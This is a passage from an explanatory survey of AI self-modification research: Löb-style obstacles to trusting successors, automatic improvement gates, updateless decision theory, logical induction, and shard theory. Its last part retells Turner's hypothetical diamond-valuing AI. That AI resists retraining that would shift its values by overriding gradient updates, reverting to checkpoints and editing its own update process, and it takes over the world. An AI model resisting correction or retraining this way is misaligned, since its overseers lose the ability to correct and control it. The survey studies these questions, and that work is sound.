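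Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop positive introspection, so the derivation stops at line 5. Both keep the assumptions that knowledge is true and beliefs are consistent, and add a requirement of modesty. In one of them, an agent believes a statement only if, as far as it can tell, it might know that the statement is true.

The knowledge half of these logics is inconsistent even without positive introspection. Take a sentence D that is equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know D, which makes D true, and we have just proved it. In both logics the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent also knows D, which is a contradiction. This argument, the *knower paradox*, does not use positive introspection, and Ahrenbach insists that a human-like agent can express sentences like D.

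This argument does not apply to mere belief, because a belief can be false. But Ahrenbach does not show that an agent with these beliefs would approve a successor. The dam's controllers also could not adopt the idea directly, because the third fact is a theorem about proofs in arithmetic, not an assumption they can drop.

Artemov argues that people have drawn too strong a lesson from Gödel's theorem. Arithmetic does not prove the single statement "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1", but it does prove that a certain procedure, given any number, produces a proof that the number does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov considers this a proof of consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert intended, and concludes that no logical barrier prevents an AI from verifying its own reasoning.

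The barrier remains for delegation. A₁ needs one statement that covers everything A₂ might do, and Weaver shows that no consistent system of this kind can always pass from "every case has a proof" to "every case holds". Consistency is also too weak for A₁'s purposes, because a consistent system can have a false axiom. Weaver's example is arithmetic with an added axiom stating that arithmetic is inconsistent. The method also does not reach much stronger successors, since arithmetic cannot give such a proof for any system that extends arithmetic and includes the standard statement of arithmetic's consistency.

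### What an automatic check can establish

The obstacle so far concerns agents that insist on proof. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what any automatic check on self-modification could achieve. They define a *gate* as a program that takes the current agent and a proposed successor and always answers yes or no. Examples include a test suite, a model that scores outputs and an automated reviewer. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them.

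Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can accept every successor that improves on the present agent and reject every one that does not. In their simplest case, an agent scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The present agent scores 0. The proposed successor runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a successor that still scores 0 or rejects an improvement that scores 1.

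The same kind of construction defeats a gate that only has to find one improvement among many proposals. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time also fails. Hiding the gate's code may prevent anyone from building the successor on which it fails, but that successor still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a human.

A gate that rejects every successor is sound but accepts no improvements. A more useful sound gate accepts a successor only with a proof that it is an improvement, which is roughly A₁'s position. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements, and by Löb's theorem these may include the agent's own equals. For a safety designer, missing an improvement is better than accepting a bad successor, because the agent only loses progress.

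Full verification becomes possible if the gate evaluates each candidate only on its behavior within a time limit, considers a fixed number of proposals, and limits the time for producing each one. The gate can then run every candidate and compare the results. The trick with the self-referring successor fails because that successor would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit.

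The restricted gate verifies only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong over many updates. For example, an agent might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one solution fast enough and breaks one of the slow ones. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate's check was correct each time, because the measured score did rise with every update. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss.

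Other recent work accepts similar limits. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should carry a proof, so that its designers can prove properties of the whole system. This is more modest than the 2013 aim because a fixed checker can stay outside the part that changes. Demski and colleagues note that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which is one reason Demski has lost interest in the proof-based route.

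### What a proof would guarantee

If A₁ could prove G for an equal successor, it would know that the water stays down whatever position A₂ chooses. If the argument repeated at each generation, the same would hold for whatever A₂ installs. The model contains no probabilities, so the guarantee has no exception for unlikely events. A₁ may install a controller with a quite different aim, provided A₁ can prove that the water will stay down. Acting only on proofs of G is therefore at best reflectively consistent, and only the achievement of G persists.

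All of this depends on T's axioms being true of the world. The axioms for the dam might state that the river never brings more than a certain amount of water in a day. If a storm brings more, the proof is still valid, but the water may rise over the top. A successor that uses the same axioms will make the same mistake. The designers could leave out the limit on the river, but then A₁ might never be able to prove any gate setting safe, and under its rule it would never move the gate.

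## Agents that trust their successors by expected utility

The proof-based controller A₁ may install A₂ only if it is certain that the water will stay down, and Löb's theorem rules out that certainty when A₂ is its equal. But an expected utility maximiser installs A₂ if it expects this to turn out at least as well as anything else it could do, even when it thinks A₂ might make a mistake.

Demski and colleagues build on this idea by saying that an agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, when it would not prefer to modify the other if it could. This trust depends on which modifications are possible, so each of their theorems covers only certain kinds of change.

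### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

Stuart Armstrong first observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilities, but he did not prove that any agent would trust its successors.

The derivation of Löb's theorem uses the fact that if T proves φ and φ → ψ, then T proves ψ. The same rule does not hold for beliefs that are only probable. Suppose an agent believes whatever it thinks is at least 90% likely, and someone rolls a ten-sided die. The agent believes that the roll is not 1. It also believes "if the roll is not 1, it is at least 3", which is false only when the roll is 2. But it does not believe that the roll is at least 3, because the chance of that is only 80%. Line 3 of the derivation needs a step of this kind, so the derivation fails there.

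Self-reference still causes some trouble for an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly. Such an agent cannot assign a consistent probability to a sentence equivalent to "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 90%". If it gave the sentence 90% or more, it would know that the sentence is false, and if it gave less, it would know that the sentence is true. In 2013, Paul Christiano and others at MIRI proposed that the agent instead know its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly. An expected utility maximiser loses very little from this small uncertainty, whereas a proof-based agent cannot act at all without a proof.

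Demski also thinks expected utility describes agents better than proof does, and would rather prove that a whole system has some safety property than have the system prove each of its actions safe.

### The effective policy

In *Understanding Trust*, every self-modifying action forces certain policy-points and has a lookalike that changes nothing. For a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the lookalike is pretending to solder so convincingly that no outside observer can tell the difference.

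Suppose a robot starts each day in a workshop, and its policy has two policy-points:

- In the workshop, rewire itself so that it keeps working when its battery is low.
- When its battery is low, recharge.

This robot will never recharge, because the rewiring overrides the second line. Its *effective policy* is to pretend to solder in the workshop and to keep working when its battery is low. One finds a policy's effective policy by replacing each self-modifying action with its lookalike and writing in the policy-points it would have forced, until no self-modifications are left. Demski and colleagues assume that this always ends in a single answer, so they exclude problems in which modifications form a loop.

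Their first theorem requires *policy fairness*, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In a fair world, an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it came to do it. For example, a world with fines for walking east is fair, since any agent can walk another way, but a world with fines for running on one type of chip is unfair. Every theorem of this kind needs some fairness assumption, because an unfair world could penalize agents for staying as they are.

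Policy fairness is still restrictive. It gives no value to changes that make a system do the same things faster or with less power, which engineers often make. One critic also asked Demski whether it matters who decides on an action. When a person programs an AI to take an action, that choice may be correlated with other people's choices, but if the AI decides for itself a thousand years later, its choice may be correlated with those of other advanced AIs. The same action could then affect others' behaviour differently. Demski regards this as a difference in how an agent arrives at its policy, which fairness is meant to ignore, but thinks it plausible that the decision theory will need generalising.

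### Deciding before learning the situation

Causal decision theory recommends its own replacement in Newcomb's problem. Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov devised in 2009, creates the same difficulty for any theory that evaluates actions only after considering what the agent has learned.

Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so a causal decision theorist refuses. So does an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for.

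Before the flip, the same agents see things differently. An agent that will pay can expect

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars

and an agent that will refuse can expect nothing. If either agent can rewrite itself before the flip so that it will pay, it gains $45 in expectation by doing so. Threats raise the same problem. A country can deter an attack by promising to retaliate, but once the attack has happened, retaliation only adds to its costs, and both theories advise against it. An agent that follows either theory would like to bind itself in advance.

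An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has no such wish, because UDT already picks the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. This agent pays in the mugging. One objection is that the $10 is really gone and the $100 never existed, and Demski has since suggested that an agent could reasonably refuse to pay if it cares only about the world it is actually in. But such an agent would also have no wish to bind itself beforehand for the other world's sake. The difficulty arises for agents that want the expected $45 before the flip but refuse to pay after it.

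UDT comes in two versions. E(u | …) denotes the expected utility given some assumption about the agent's policy π*, always computed with the agent's initial probabilities.

- UDT 1.0 considers one observation o at a time and picks the action a with the highest E(u | π*(o) = a).
- UDT 1.1, which Dai introduced in 2010, picks the entire policy π with the highest E(u | π* = π).

### Choosing the whole policy at once

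*Understanding Trust* proves (Theorem 1) that, under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. Let πₘ be any policy that includes self-modification, and let π′ be its effective policy. Since π′ contains no self-modifications, it is its own effective policy. So πₘ and π′ have the same effective policy and, by fairness, the same expected utility, which means UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer πₘ to π′.

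In the mugging, for example, an agent that rewrites itself before the flip so that it pays has the same effective policy as one that pretends to rewrite itself and pays. Both policies are worth $45.

Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying. UDT 1.1 makes every choice in one calculation, leaving the agent no later decision to trust. A powerful agent could not work this way either, because with ten possible actions for each of a hundred observations, it would have to compare 10¹⁰⁰ policies. The theorem therefore avoids the Vingean principle, which requires an agent to trust choices it cannot yet predict. UDT 1.0 is more promising, because it compares only the ten actions for the observation it has made and stays uncertain about its other choices.

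### When single choices fail to coordinate

Dai noticed a weakness in UDT 1.0. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and has it press again. It wins $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules throughout.

At each press, UDT 1.0 chooses only that press. Let q be the probability it gives to its other press being red. Then:

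- pressing red is worth 5q;
- pressing green is worth 10(1 − q).

Red is better when 5q is more than 10 − 10q, that is, when q is above 2/3. If the agent thinks its other press is 90% likely to be red, red is worth $4.50 and green $1. It therefore presses red both times and wins $5, which makes its pessimistic belief correct.

If the agent can rewrite itself at the first press, it prefers to, because pressing green and forcing its second press to be green wins it $10 for certain. UDT 1.1 avoids this problem because it compares the four possible pairs of presses and picks green twice. UDT 1.0 would also pick green if the agent weren't told which turn it was on, because both presses would then be responses to the same observation and a single choice would determine both.

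A theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude games like this one. Theorem 2 excludes them by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then the agent also judges each of that policy's individual actions at least as good as its own. The assumption fails in the button game, because pressing green twice beats pressing red twice, but the pessimistic agent judges each green press worse. If the assumption holds and the world is fair, the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. The effective version of its policy contains no self-modifications and is just as good as the policy itself, so the agent judges each action in the effective version at least as good as its own. Demski and colleagues regard the assumption as bold and unjustifiable, since the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it thinks its own decisions are good.

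### Trusting a choice the agent cannot foresee

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from assumptions about how the agent understands its own decision-making. Suppose the agent has observed o and is considering a self-modifying action m, which would force it to take action b when it observes o′. Let m̂ be the lookalike of m. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* A self-modifying action forces exactly one policy-point, for a different observation, and cannot force another self-modification.
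- *Fine-grained fairness.* Taking m is worth exactly as much as taking m̂ in the case where the agent would choose b at o′ anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. The agent can look for the best pair of actions, one for o and one for o′. It expects to do at least as well by relying on whatever action at o′ belongs to the best pair as it would with the best pair it could name.
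- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the action that looks best at o′ on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so that at every observation it takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. It need not know which action that is.

Let V(a) be the expected utility of taking a at o, and V(a, b) the expected utility of taking a at o and b at o′. Below, "the highest" means the highest over actions a that do not modify the agent.

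1. V(m) = V(m̂, b), by fine-grained fairness. Limited self-modification ensures that forcing b is the only change m makes.
2. V(m̂, b) ≤ the highest V(a, b), because m̂ is one of the actions a.
3. The highest V(a, b) ≤ the highest V(a, b′) over every possible action b′ at o′, because b is one of them.
4. This is ≤ the highest V(a, "whichever action belongs to the best pair"), by faith in joint argmax.
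5. This equals the highest V(a, "whichever action looks best on its own"), by action coordination.
6. This equals the highest V(a), by knowledge of decision procedure. The agent is already certain that it will take the action that looks best, so the condition adds nothing.

So V(m) is at most the highest V(a), and some action that leaves the agent unmodified is at least as good as m. Steps 4 to 6 satisfy the Vingean principle because the agent describes its later action only as the result of a certain procedure.

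The button game shows how strong the assumptions are. Suppose the agent is optimistic and thinks its second press is 99% likely to be green. Pressing green is then worth $9.90, so it would press green even if it couldn't rewrite itself. But pressing green and forcing the second press to be green is worth $10, so it still prefers to rewrite itself. The agent may be certain that it will press whichever button its later calculation favours, and only slightly unsure which button that will be. Theorem 3 applies only if it has no doubt about that either.

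### Approval without commitment

Theorem 3 rules out a strict preference for self-modification but not a tie, which an agent may settle either way. Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 is reflectively consistent, since the agent approves of remaining as it is, but the theorem does not show that it is reflectively stable.

Ties could matter for safety. The chess agent that plays only White can delete its interest in winning as Black without losing expected utility. Likewise, a dam controller that is certain the river will never pass some level loses no expected utility by overwriting a safeguard meant for higher water. Breaking ties in favour of not self-modifying would prevent this, but only for the kinds of modification that the theorem covers.

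Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and criticise several parts of them. They expect to loosen the severe limits on self-modification but not to remove them entirely, because an agent that changes itself permanently in infinitely many situations never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences. In their model, self-modifying actions also always work and directly overwrite policy-points, whereas a real agent would edit its code and could make a mistake.

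They also find faith in joint argmax too strong. An agent that satisfies it must know, or overestimate, how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to calculate expected values of its own expected values, and the 2013 framework for doing so without contradiction is too demanding for any real computer.

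### Agents that are unsure of their own calculations

Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real agent is unsure what a long calculation will produce until it finishes, and its own later decisions are calculations of this kind. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) described an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. They call algorithms of this type *logical inductors*. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where simple trading programs bet on which statements are true, and errors that such a program could exploit indefinitely do not last.

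Sam Eisenstat used a logical inductor to prove a restricted tiling result. Each day the agent chooses one of two actions, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its choices, with later choices mattering less and less. For any efficient procedure and any fixed number of days, the agent's estimate of what it would gain by letting the procedure choose in its place for that long tends to zero or below. This gain is rescaled to correct for the shrinking importance of later choices.

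The proof builds trust one day at a time. Today the agent prefers its own choice to the rival's, because it always takes the action it rates highest. It predicts that after following the rival today, it would prefer its own choice tomorrow. Since its present estimate matches its prediction of tomorrow's estimate, it prefers to choose for itself on both days. The argument assumes that the agent learns to value "whatever I choose" as highly as the action it does choose, even if its recent actions had been different.

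The agent has to work out the rival's choices in advance, so the rival cannot react to the agent's future beliefs. The result therefore gives an agent reason to trust itself over simpler procedures, but it does not cover equally capable successors. The trust also extends only for a fixed number of days. An agent might be confident about each day's swimming and still refuse to set out for an island that keeps receding, because its small doubts about each day add up. Utility depends only on the agent's own actions, so the setting cannot include a predictor such as Omega, and the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

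Demski and colleagues want to combine logical induction with UDT, but UDT relies on what the agent would have committed to at the start, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They want the agent to behave as if it had learned from its later thinking unless there is a reason not to, and they illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging.

In the variant, Omega's coin is biased. The agent considers every degree of bias equally likely and sees some practice flips first. Suppose it sees 30 flips, all heads, so that the probability of heads on the real flip is 31/32. There are two versions:

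- Omega asks only what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips. Paying is then worth 100 × 1/32 − 10 × 31/32, a loss of about $6.56, so UDT 1.1 refuses. It pays only when the probability of heads is below 10/11.
- Omega takes the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice flips it might have seen, as the chance of handing over the $100. UDT 1.1 then ignores the practice flips and pays, as it would with a fair coin.

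In each version, UDT uses the evidence exactly when Omega does. An agent whose first beliefs were poor could recover if its calculations counted as evidence in the same way, but it isn't clear what an "observation" is when an agent learns by thinking. Eisenstat has proposed treating the agent's complete list of probabilities as the observation. A statement of that list is too long for the inductor to have assigned it a probability, so Eisenstat adds rules for such statements. Under these rules, each day's change of belief counts as ordinary learning from evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further conditions, UDT 1.0 will work in this setting, but they don't have a tiling theorem for it yet.

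### An attempt to remove omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to prove Theorem 3 for an agent that learns from its mistakes. The note has no named author or date, but it cites a manuscript from 16 September 2025 and was online by June 2026. It is probably by Eduard Kapelko. It appears on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics whose projects include a paper on "cyclic ablation", and Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) describes experiments on repeatedly removing deception from a small language model.

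It first allows faith in joint argmax to hold only approximately. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε and the other assumptions hold exactly, a self-modifying action is better than the best alternative by at most ε. Later steps in the chain do not enlarge the error. In the button game with 1% doubt, ε is $0.10, exactly what the agent would gain by forcing its second press.

The note then considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and corrects its estimates. Under further conditions, its preference for modifying itself, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero. An average can tend to zero even if large errors keep occurring, as long as they become rare. For example, an agent that made large errors only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make ten in its first thousand rounds. The result is therefore less reassuring for changes that the agent cannot undo,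 because a single large error is enough to cause one.

The further conditions are also substantial. One is an independence condition, which says that what the agent does in one situation tells it nothing about what it would do in another. Another is that the action with the highest true value is not a self-modification, which is very close to the conclusion. In this version, the theorem therefore mainly shows that the agent will learn a fact that the note has assumed. A variant drops the independence condition but keeps the assumption about the highest-valued action, and it applies only where the agent's chosen action is best whatever it does later.

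A stronger version needs neither condition. The agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. It eventually learns the value of the best combination, and under fine-grained fairness no self-modification can be worth more. This works only if the situation keeps recurring, the average reward for each combination stays the same, and the agent can survive its experiments. For example, a dam controller would have to keep trying the combination in which it shuts the gate during a flood.

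*Tiling Without Omniscience* still assumes that a self-modification forces only one policy-point and that the successor uses the same inductor as its predecessor. If an agent built a separate system with its own beliefs, the proof would have to compare two sets of probabilities, a problem the note leaves open.

### Demski's current work

Demski followed *Understanding Trust* with a second paper in September 2025. In it, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation, and there is no longer a separate class of self-modifying actions that are certain to work. In January 2026 Demski called this an incremental improvement, and planned that year to build on Eisenstat's work to find a formal account of concepts that could describe trust between agents that divide up the world differently.

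In a later essay, Demski defends UDT but considers its dependence on a prior a real drawback. Theories that update require only the agent's present beliefs, whereas UDT also requires the beliefs the agent started from. This drawback is greater when two agents have different concepts, as with a person and an AI. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes self-trust as the simpler case to study first in order to learn when people can justifiably trust AI systems.

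Demski's agenda also includes agents without one fixed utility function. One proposal is to let the traders inside a logical inductor have values as well as beliefs, which Demski notes is similar to some ideas in shard theory.

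## How contextual values are supposed to persist through self-reflection

Tiling theorems assume an agent that already has a goal. Turner and Pope start with how reward gives an agent its values, then consider what happens to those values once the agent understands itself. The fullest account is Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a story about an imagined AI that learns to value diamonds. A commenter on the forum post *value drift threat models* called it the only direct approach they knew of to keeping values stable in deep networks. Turner offers the story as a template and expects many of its details to be wrong.

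### How reward builds a shard

*shard theory is it true for humans* (2024) retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who enjoys drinking juice. Reward follows the first sips, and the baby's brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to them, such as grabbing a pouch within reach. This makes the baby more likely to grab the next pouch it sees. Later rewards strengthen other steps, such as moving around to find a pouch. Together these learned tendencies form a juice-shard.

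*Credit assignment* selects which recent thoughts and actions to strengthen. In a neural network, gradient updates do this. The outside world influences credit assignment only through its effect on the mind. Turner imagines captors who blindfold someone and fake the taste, smell and feel of a lollipop, using electrical stimulation for the taste. The victim does not come to like electricity, because no thought of electricity came before the reward.

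Reward therefore shapes an agent's values without needing to be one of them. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope compared reward to a chisel and said that GPT-4's goal is not to predict text accurately, even though its training rewarded accurate prediction.

Turner describes a candy-shard as a bundle of small rules, such as these:

- If candy is in the centre of view, grab it.
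- If hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and the current plan could lead to candy, make getting candy a subgoal.
- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

A real shard might contain thousands of such rules. Someone who lost the salivation rule would still value candy, so Turner thinks a value can survive many small changes. Each rule acts only when its condition holds, so a shard is active only in some contexts. Those contexts depend on where past rewards occurred. For example, Turner suggests that people care more about a friend they can see because most of the rewards that built the friendship came when the friend was present.

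*Bidding* is a metaphor for how shards affect planning. When the agent considers a rough plan, its *world model*, the part that makes predictions, estimates the results. Each active shard then bids for the plan, making the agent more likely to carry it out, or against it, making the agent less likely to do so. Suppose someone is near a bag of pretzels, and their pretzel-shard adds 3 points to staying and eating while their wish to be on time adds 2 points to leaving. They stay and eat. In a room without pretzels, the pretzel-shard adds nothing and they leave.

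Turner has also sketched a planner with a single diamond-shard. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, and accepts the first one it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no improvement. The shard guides each step of the search, and unlike an ideal maximiser, the agent never ranks every possible plan.

The evidence from animals only partly fits this model. Pope describes an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer. Their past experience of it was entirely unpleasant, so a shard built only from reward would have kept them away. Pope thinks inborn circuits learn which things are salty and can make the rat seek them out when its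 body needs salt.

*shard theory is it true for humans* finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles established accounts of learning, such as conditioning, but that the theory does not address top-down influences in the brain, which may make value learning less local. The overview *Shard Theory* concedes that the theory fails to explain some facts about people, which might falsify it. Turner's story assumes that the theory applies to AI, but Turner lists this as an open question and hopes that interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of networks, will answer it.

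### An AI that learns to value diamonds

Turner chose diamonds to avoid the difficulty of saying what people value, while still testing whether training can give an AI an intended value. The story therefore counts as a success if the AI makes a great many diamonds, even though it kills everyone along the way. The AI need not make as many as possible, and Turner thinks a pure diamond maximiser would be extremely hard to train.

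The AI first learns to predict a large, varied dataset, and then to control a robot body by imitating people. It should then have a concept of a diamond. Engineers next reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Only the concept "diamond" separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so the updates should tie the AI's behaviour to that concept. The AI doesn't yet know about its training, so it cannot be faking an interest in diamonds.

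The tasks become harder and include chess games and mazes, each with a diamond at the end. A maze also strengthens a maze-solving shard, but every task strengthens the diamond-shard, so it becomes the strongest shard and is active in most situations. To stop the AI from settling for a few diamonds, the engineers also offer it gambles. They penalize it for taking two certain diamonds and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average.

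Along the way, the AI also develops a power-seeking shard, because gaining power helps with many tasks. Other shards form for games, human approval and reward itself, which Turner expects to be weaker.

Turner gives reasons for each of these steps, but he assumes that the diamond concept and the diamond-shard form as intended, and he lists both assumptions as open questions. Because these questions concern early training, researchers could study them in current models.

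In the comments, John Wentworth objected that people make systematic mistakes when they give rewards. For example, a simulated robot learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. Shards that fit such mistakes would earn more reward than the intended shard and might come to control the AI. Turner thinks moderate errors would only skew the result. If engineers rewarded 99% of approaches to cut diamonds and 90% of approaches to uncut ones, the AI might just like cut diamonds somewhat more. Wentworth also noted that the training rewards being near diamonds but not making them. Turner replied that engineers could add diamond-making tasks, but he expected an AI that wants to acquire diamonds to start making them anyway.

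Another commenter pointed out that the story depends on early training having a lasting influence on later training. Each update changes a very large network's parameters only slightly, so what the network learns first may matter less. Larger networks also train on more data, which might restore the influence of early training, and the commenter was unsure which effect would be stronger.

### Learning to predict its own shards

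The AI keeps learning to predict its next observations. These depend on its actions, so it must also predict its own behavior. In Turner's example, someone who wants pretzels only when near them imagines walking past a bag of pretzels on the way out of the house. If they don't foresee that the bag will activate their pretzel-shard, they will wrongly predict that they will leave without eating any.

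For the same reason, the AI learns which shards will be active in which situations. Gradient updates change how it behaves later, so it also learns roughly how training will change its shards. Turner argues that nearly any shard would bid to learn more about the training process, because this knowledge helps with almost any aim.

There is a clear argument for this step only if the AI keeps learning from data that its own actions affect. During its first stage of training, the data doesn't depend on the AI's actions, so the AI doesn't need to predict itself.

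Turner leaves open whether a sudden gain in self-knowledge would disturb the shards. An AI that has always believed it is a robot might discover that it runs on computers spread across a server farm. It would then be unclear what counts as being near a diamond, and a shard that depends on that concept might no longer activate when it used to.

### Rejecting plans that would cause value drift

Turner defines value drift as a substantial change, caused by reward, in the balance of power among the shards that are active in everyday situations. The definition includes changes that an agent would welcome, such as becoming calmer through anger management, but the diamond story concerns only changes that the AI's present values oppose.

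Suppose the AI is deciding whether to continue training on tasks that reward gaining power. It predicts that the updates will strengthen its power-seeking shard relative to its diamond-shard, so its later self will make fewer diamonds. The diamond-shard bids against the plan and outweighs the other shards, so the AI rejects it. This is the Gandhi argument with shards in place of a single goal, and it requires the same foresight.

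It also requires the diamond-shard to be active, and strong enough to prevail, when the AI considers the plan. Turner assumes this, reasoning that varied training has made the diamond-shard active in almost every situation.

The diamond-shard must also respond to diamonds that the AI only predicts. A rule such as "if a diamond is nearby, approach it" gives the AI no reason to protect its future interest in diamonds. In the story, the shard comes to respond to predicted diamonds by connecting to the AI's general ability to plan. One commenter objected that shard theory has "a big hole in the middle" between such simple rules and shards that can negotiate with each other. Turner thought the gap was somewhat smaller but still substantial.

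Some shards may favour value drift. Turner imagines Alice, an atheist who is dating a religious man, Rick. She has developed shards for making him happy and winning his approval. Converting would please him, but her other values would oppose a plan to convert for that reason. Her Rick-shards instead bid for going to church because it is respectful, or interesting, or a chance to spend time with him. She goes, finds it rewarding, develops a religion-shard and converts.

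A commenter asked how the Rick-shards could hide the likely outcome from her other shards when all of them rely on the same world model. Turner's best guess was that some planning happens outside awareness and doesn't involve every shard. If this is right and applies to AI, a diamond-shard might fail to bid against a harmful plan because the AI never makes the relevant prediction where that shard can respond to it.

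### Later checkpoints as successors

The AI wants its successors, including its future checkpoints, to be more capable without losing its interest in diamonds, so it has an alignment problem of its own. Turner describes three ways this could go wrong and suggests what the AI might do about each.

| Danger | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Further updates make the AI care less about diamonds | Override the updates, or return to an earlier checkpoint when a tripwire detects drift |
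| A new situation activates the power-seeking shard more strongly than training did | Limit how strongly each shard can become active |
| Some shards bid for a sudden self-modification that would give them control | Return to an earlier checkpoint when a tripwire detects the change |

The AI could also test each update on a sandboxed copy of itself while several copies of its current version watch. If it could not understand what an update had changed, it would reject the update, perhaps by temporarily setting the update size to zero. If it noticed only afterwards that its values had drifted, it could restore a backup, provided the changed values still gave it a reason to.

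Another method uses credit assignment. Someone who knew that a kidnapper was about to stimulate their brain's reward centre could in principle protect their values by vividly imagining that they were saving a puppy, so that the reward strengthened their altruism. Turner doubts that people can fool their own brains this well, but thinks an AI could write an exception into its own update process. A commenter noted that this trick helps only when the dangerous rewards are rare and predictable, and does nothing about drift between an AI and a separate AI that it builds.

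Turner expects an AI to have several advantages over people in aligning its successors:

- It can read and change its own parameters and activations, and inspect its training code, data, logs and earlier checkpoints.
- It can make backups of itself and compress itself into other networks.
- It can predict some of its own decisions by introspection.
- It can find its own concepts and circuits by comparing introspection with measurements of its network.
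- Its successors run on modified versions of its own thinking, so it can reasonably expect to understand their values.
- It can experiment on sandboxed copies, with automatic tripwires for severe drift.

Turner bases this list on what software makes possible and on the assumption that the AI has, or will get, full access to itself. A developer might withhold that access, but in the story the AI takes over the world, and nobody can then limit what it does to itself.

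Pope was less confident about introspection in 2023. Pope said on AXRP that GPT-4 was much less aware of its own workings than a person is, and that ChatGPT was often completely wrong about how it thought, although its answers still gave researchers some evidence. An AI with such limited self-knowledge would need to rely more on measurement.

If the successor is much more capable than the AI, the AI again faces the problem behind the Vingean principle, because it must trust choices that it cannot predict. Turner answers that the successor will be a modified version of the AI's present self. This answer is more plausible for one small update than for a long series of them, and Turner gives no theorem for either case.

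### Not fooling its own values

An AI might also stop pursuing diamonds if it finds a plan that looks excellent only because it exploits a flaw in how the AI judges plans. An agent that picks the best-looking option tends to pick one it overrates, an effect called the *optimiser's curse*, which grows with the number of options compared.

Turner illustrates the danger with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard itself. In the first case, he has reason to search for anything that would earn her approval, including ways to deceive her. In the second, he has no such reason, because deceiving her or himself would not get the work done.

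By the same argument, an AI that values diamonds will not look for thoughts that would trick its diamond-shard, because it predicts that being tricked would lead to fewer diamonds. Likewise, someone who values time with friends would reject a plan to find whatever thought most strongly triggers that value, because they can foresee that it would leave them daydreaming alone.

A commenter asked how searching for such a plan differs from thinking for a long time, since an agent that considers enough plans will come across the misleading ones whether or not it wants to. Turner answered that a reflective agent also decides which plans to think about, and can avoid lines of thought it expects to mislead it. This argument works only when the agent can foresee that a line of thought will mislead it. Turner accepts that an AI might still choose an overrated plan by accident, but expects such errors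 to be much smaller than those of an agent that looks for overrated plans.

### Turner's conditions for a shard to last

A shard can be strong without lasting. Nate Soares, a critic of the diamond story, argued that many learned values would not survive once an AI reflected on them. In reply, Turner set two conditions for a shard to persist:

- It must be active in a broad range of situations, including when the agent reflects on itself.
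- Other powerful shards must not directly oppose it.

A contextual value can be strong and still not survive self-reflection. Turner gives the example of a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes angry and abusive whenever he is there with his wife. The anger controls him in that house, but it is inactive when he is elsewhere thinking about his life, and his other values oppose it. If he knows about the pattern, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the anger.

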